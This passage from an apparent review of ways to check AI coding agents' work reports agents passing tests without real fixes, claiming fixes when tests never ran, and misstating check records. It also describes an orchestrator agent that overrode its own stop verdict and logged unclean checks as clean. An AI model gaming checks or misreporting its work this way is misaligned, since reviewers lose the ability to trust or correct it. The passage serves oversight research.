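A repair can pass its checks without fixing the reported problem. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined 118 attempts by two open models to repair 31 software problems. Programs often hold back output to send it in batches, and a flush sends whatever is waiting. In one of the problems, from Django, calling flush on a certain output object had no effect. The agent's repair made every write trigger a flush, but calling flush directly still had no effect.

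The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text and then checks for at least one flush, but the writes alone were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the flush call, the repair failed. The repair also caused a new error with output objects that support writing but not flushing. The diff, the passing test and the claim of a fix all agreed with one another, but what the user had asked for still didn't work.

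Sometimes the tests never start. One agent repairing pytest, a program that runs tests, deleted the return value of a function that pytest needs to start. None of the four checks ran, so their result was unknown rather than failed. After a similar edit to Django, an agent reported a fix even though neither of the test suites it had requested had started.

Agents also write scripts that imitate part of a program and then test the imitation. Gao found five such cases in which the script passed on the original faulty code, the agent's repair and the correct repair, although only the correct repair met the real requirement. Two of the five agents submitted their work after the script passed. Guo and colleagues keep only tests that fail on the original code, a rule that would have excluded all five scripts.

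A model can write an inaccurate report from an accurate test record. In another of Gao's experiments, two models received records of completed checks, some with parts missing, and reported the results. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but 16 of the 128 responses misstated a fact in the record and another 11 claimed more than the record covered. A reviewer who read only the verdicts would have missed these errors. Gao's cases come from small models, and several were chosen because they were instructive, so they show how passing checks can mislead, but not how often.

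The quality of tests depends partly on who writes them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build three small services from written specifications and test its own work. They then gave the specifications to a verifier, a copy of the same model that had not seen the building conversation. The verifier wrote tests from the specifications, then read the code and added more. To compare the builder's tests with the verifier's, they ran both sets on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

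| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | none |
| A fresh verifier, from the specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| A fresh verifier, from the specification and the code together | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| A fresh verifier, from the specification first and the code afterwards | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| A verifier from another company, same order | 85.1% | 70,000 |

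The fresh verifier detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often, a statistically significant difference. The two typically differed on faults in subtle cases that the builder had handled correctly but never tested. GPT-5.5, the only model from another company, did no better than the builder. With only one such model, the result may reflect its abilities more than any weakness of mixing models from different companies.

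The verifiers that read the specification before the code also reported at least one unclear point in 91% of runs, including some that the researchers had left open on purpose. Their questions might have exposed the time-zone problem, because the instruction "store all dates in UTC" doesn't cover what to do with old records. A verifier might also have written a test for a late appointment. But none of the verifiers asked whether an administrator could read everybody's documents, an open question that the researchers had used as an example in their paper.

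False alarms were a problem here too. If a failing test had been enough to stop a release, the most thorough verifier would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of these alarms came from a bug in the researchers' software, which ran some tests incorrectly. With the bug fixed, the tests would still have blocked eight. When the builder received the failures, it noticed the bug and refused to change its code. Every program it wrote was correct, so the study measures how well tests detect planted faults, not how many of an agent's own mistakes a second set of tests would catch.

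### Declaring changes before making them

Tests check behaviour, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the agent changed anything it had no reason to change. One approach is to have the agent list the files it will change before it starts, then compare the list with what it changed. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied their own use of such a system on nine pieces of work in seven projects, which ranged from scientific software to books. For each task, an orchestrator agent sent a separate executor agent a description and a list of files it could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the names, sizes and modification times of all files in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. Any undeclared change was supposed to stop the work.

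The executor kept to its list almost every time. In 247 checks, the orchestrator reported undeclared changes 11 times. Six came from software that syncs files with online storage, three from changes the orchestrator made outside any task, mostly at Abdo and Brom's request, and one from a command that rebuilt files during testing. Only one came from the executor, which had run an extra syntax check. Abdo and Brom had no comparison without the lists, so they do not claim that the lists caused this good behaviour.

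Enforcement was weaker than the declarations. The check stopped the round in four of the 11 cases. In another, the orchestrator recorded that the work should stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original verdict remained, but the work went on anyway. Reading all the rows also turned up undeclared changes in checks the orchestrator had recorded as clean. The same model carried out the rules and recorded whether it had followed them, so the record has the same weakness as any work report.

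A program can do this job more strictly, since comparing two lists needs no judgment. Abdo and Brom describe Claim Plane, a system in which agents declare their intended changes and a program blocks any undeclared change that passes through it. The declaration itself may also help. They cite a pilot with 76 pairs of scenarios in which Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, never acted outside its task when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. When only that statement was removed, it acted outside its task in 17% of runs.

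The main drawback is the amount of planning. In Abdo and Brom's system, the user approved four documents before any work began, and a reviewing agent used at least 11.7 million tokens to check them over 111 reviews. Their check also covers only one folder, so it would miss an agent that renames its account in a chat system. It would also miss the billing export in the date change, because the agent never touched that file. If the agent had declared its files after step 112, comparing the declaration with the diff would expose the gap, much as the list from that step would. No comparison of files would catch the time-zone assumption, because it is in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

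### Training agents to admit failures

Agents can also report their own omissions when asked. Guo and colleagues found that agents' self-reports revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions, but note that this depends on the agent being honest.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to train for that honesty, which they tried on a version of GPT-5. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, a separate account of where it did and did not follow its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

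The researchers tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or exploiting a weak test. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This number is low partly because the model often behaved well, so it doesn't mean that confessions reveal 95.6% of failures. The model often confessed to things its answer had concealed, but the researchers describe the improvement from training as modest.

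The developer has to train the model to write confessions, but the reviewer only has one more short text to read. The main limit is that a model can report only what it noticed and still has in its context. At the end of the date change, an agent might report that it guessed the time zone. It could not report the midnight error, which it never noticed, or the missed billing export if the list from step 112 had dropped out of its context.

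Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, and training on a confession grader's verdict carries the same risk. An agent could also protect itself by confessing to everything. If a report listed 30 possible shortcomings, 28 of them trivial, a reviewer who spent four minutes on each would need two hours to check them all, and might stop before reaching the two that mattered.

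### Reading raw steps at random

A reviewer can do without the agent's account, and without a second model, by reading some of the original steps chosen at random. Neither the agent nor a summariser can influence what she sees. Suppose K of the N steps in a run show a problem and she reads m of them. The chance that she misses all K is

C(N − K, m) / C(N, m) ≈ (1 − m/N)^K

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from N. The table gives the number of steps she has to read in a run of 2,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one problem. It assumes half a minute per step, and that she recognises a problem when she sees one.

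| Steps that show a problem | Steps to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 15.8 hours |
| 5 | 901 | 7.5 hours |
| 20 | 277 | 2.3 hours |
| 100 | 58 | 29 minutes |

Reading a random sample of steps works for problems that recur, such as an agent that keeps skipping failed tests, but is nearly useless for finding a single bad decision. The number of steps a reviewer has to read depends more on how often the problem occurs than on the length of the run. If 1% of the steps show a problem, she has to read 277 of 2,000 steps, or 296 of 20,000, for a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them. If she recognises only 70% of the problems she reads, she needs about 400 of the 2,000 steps instead of 277.

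Narrowing the set of steps to choose from helps a reviewer more than reading more steps. In the "Alex Turner" run, two of the 98 actions mattered, and a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only 19% of the time. A program that listed only the actions that write, send or delete something could show the reviewer both of the actions that mattered, provided that the log recorded them.

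A reviewer can also audit the other methods by checking randomly chosen claims. Of the 576 claims in 100 reports, FaithDetector would leave about 463 unflagged, and about 15 of those would be false. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15, she would have to check 83 unflagged claims, which takes about five and a half hours. She could spread that work over several weeks of reports and learn roughly how often the detector misses false claims in her own team's work, where the published rates may not hold. If she found many more than those rates predict, she would know to rely on it less.
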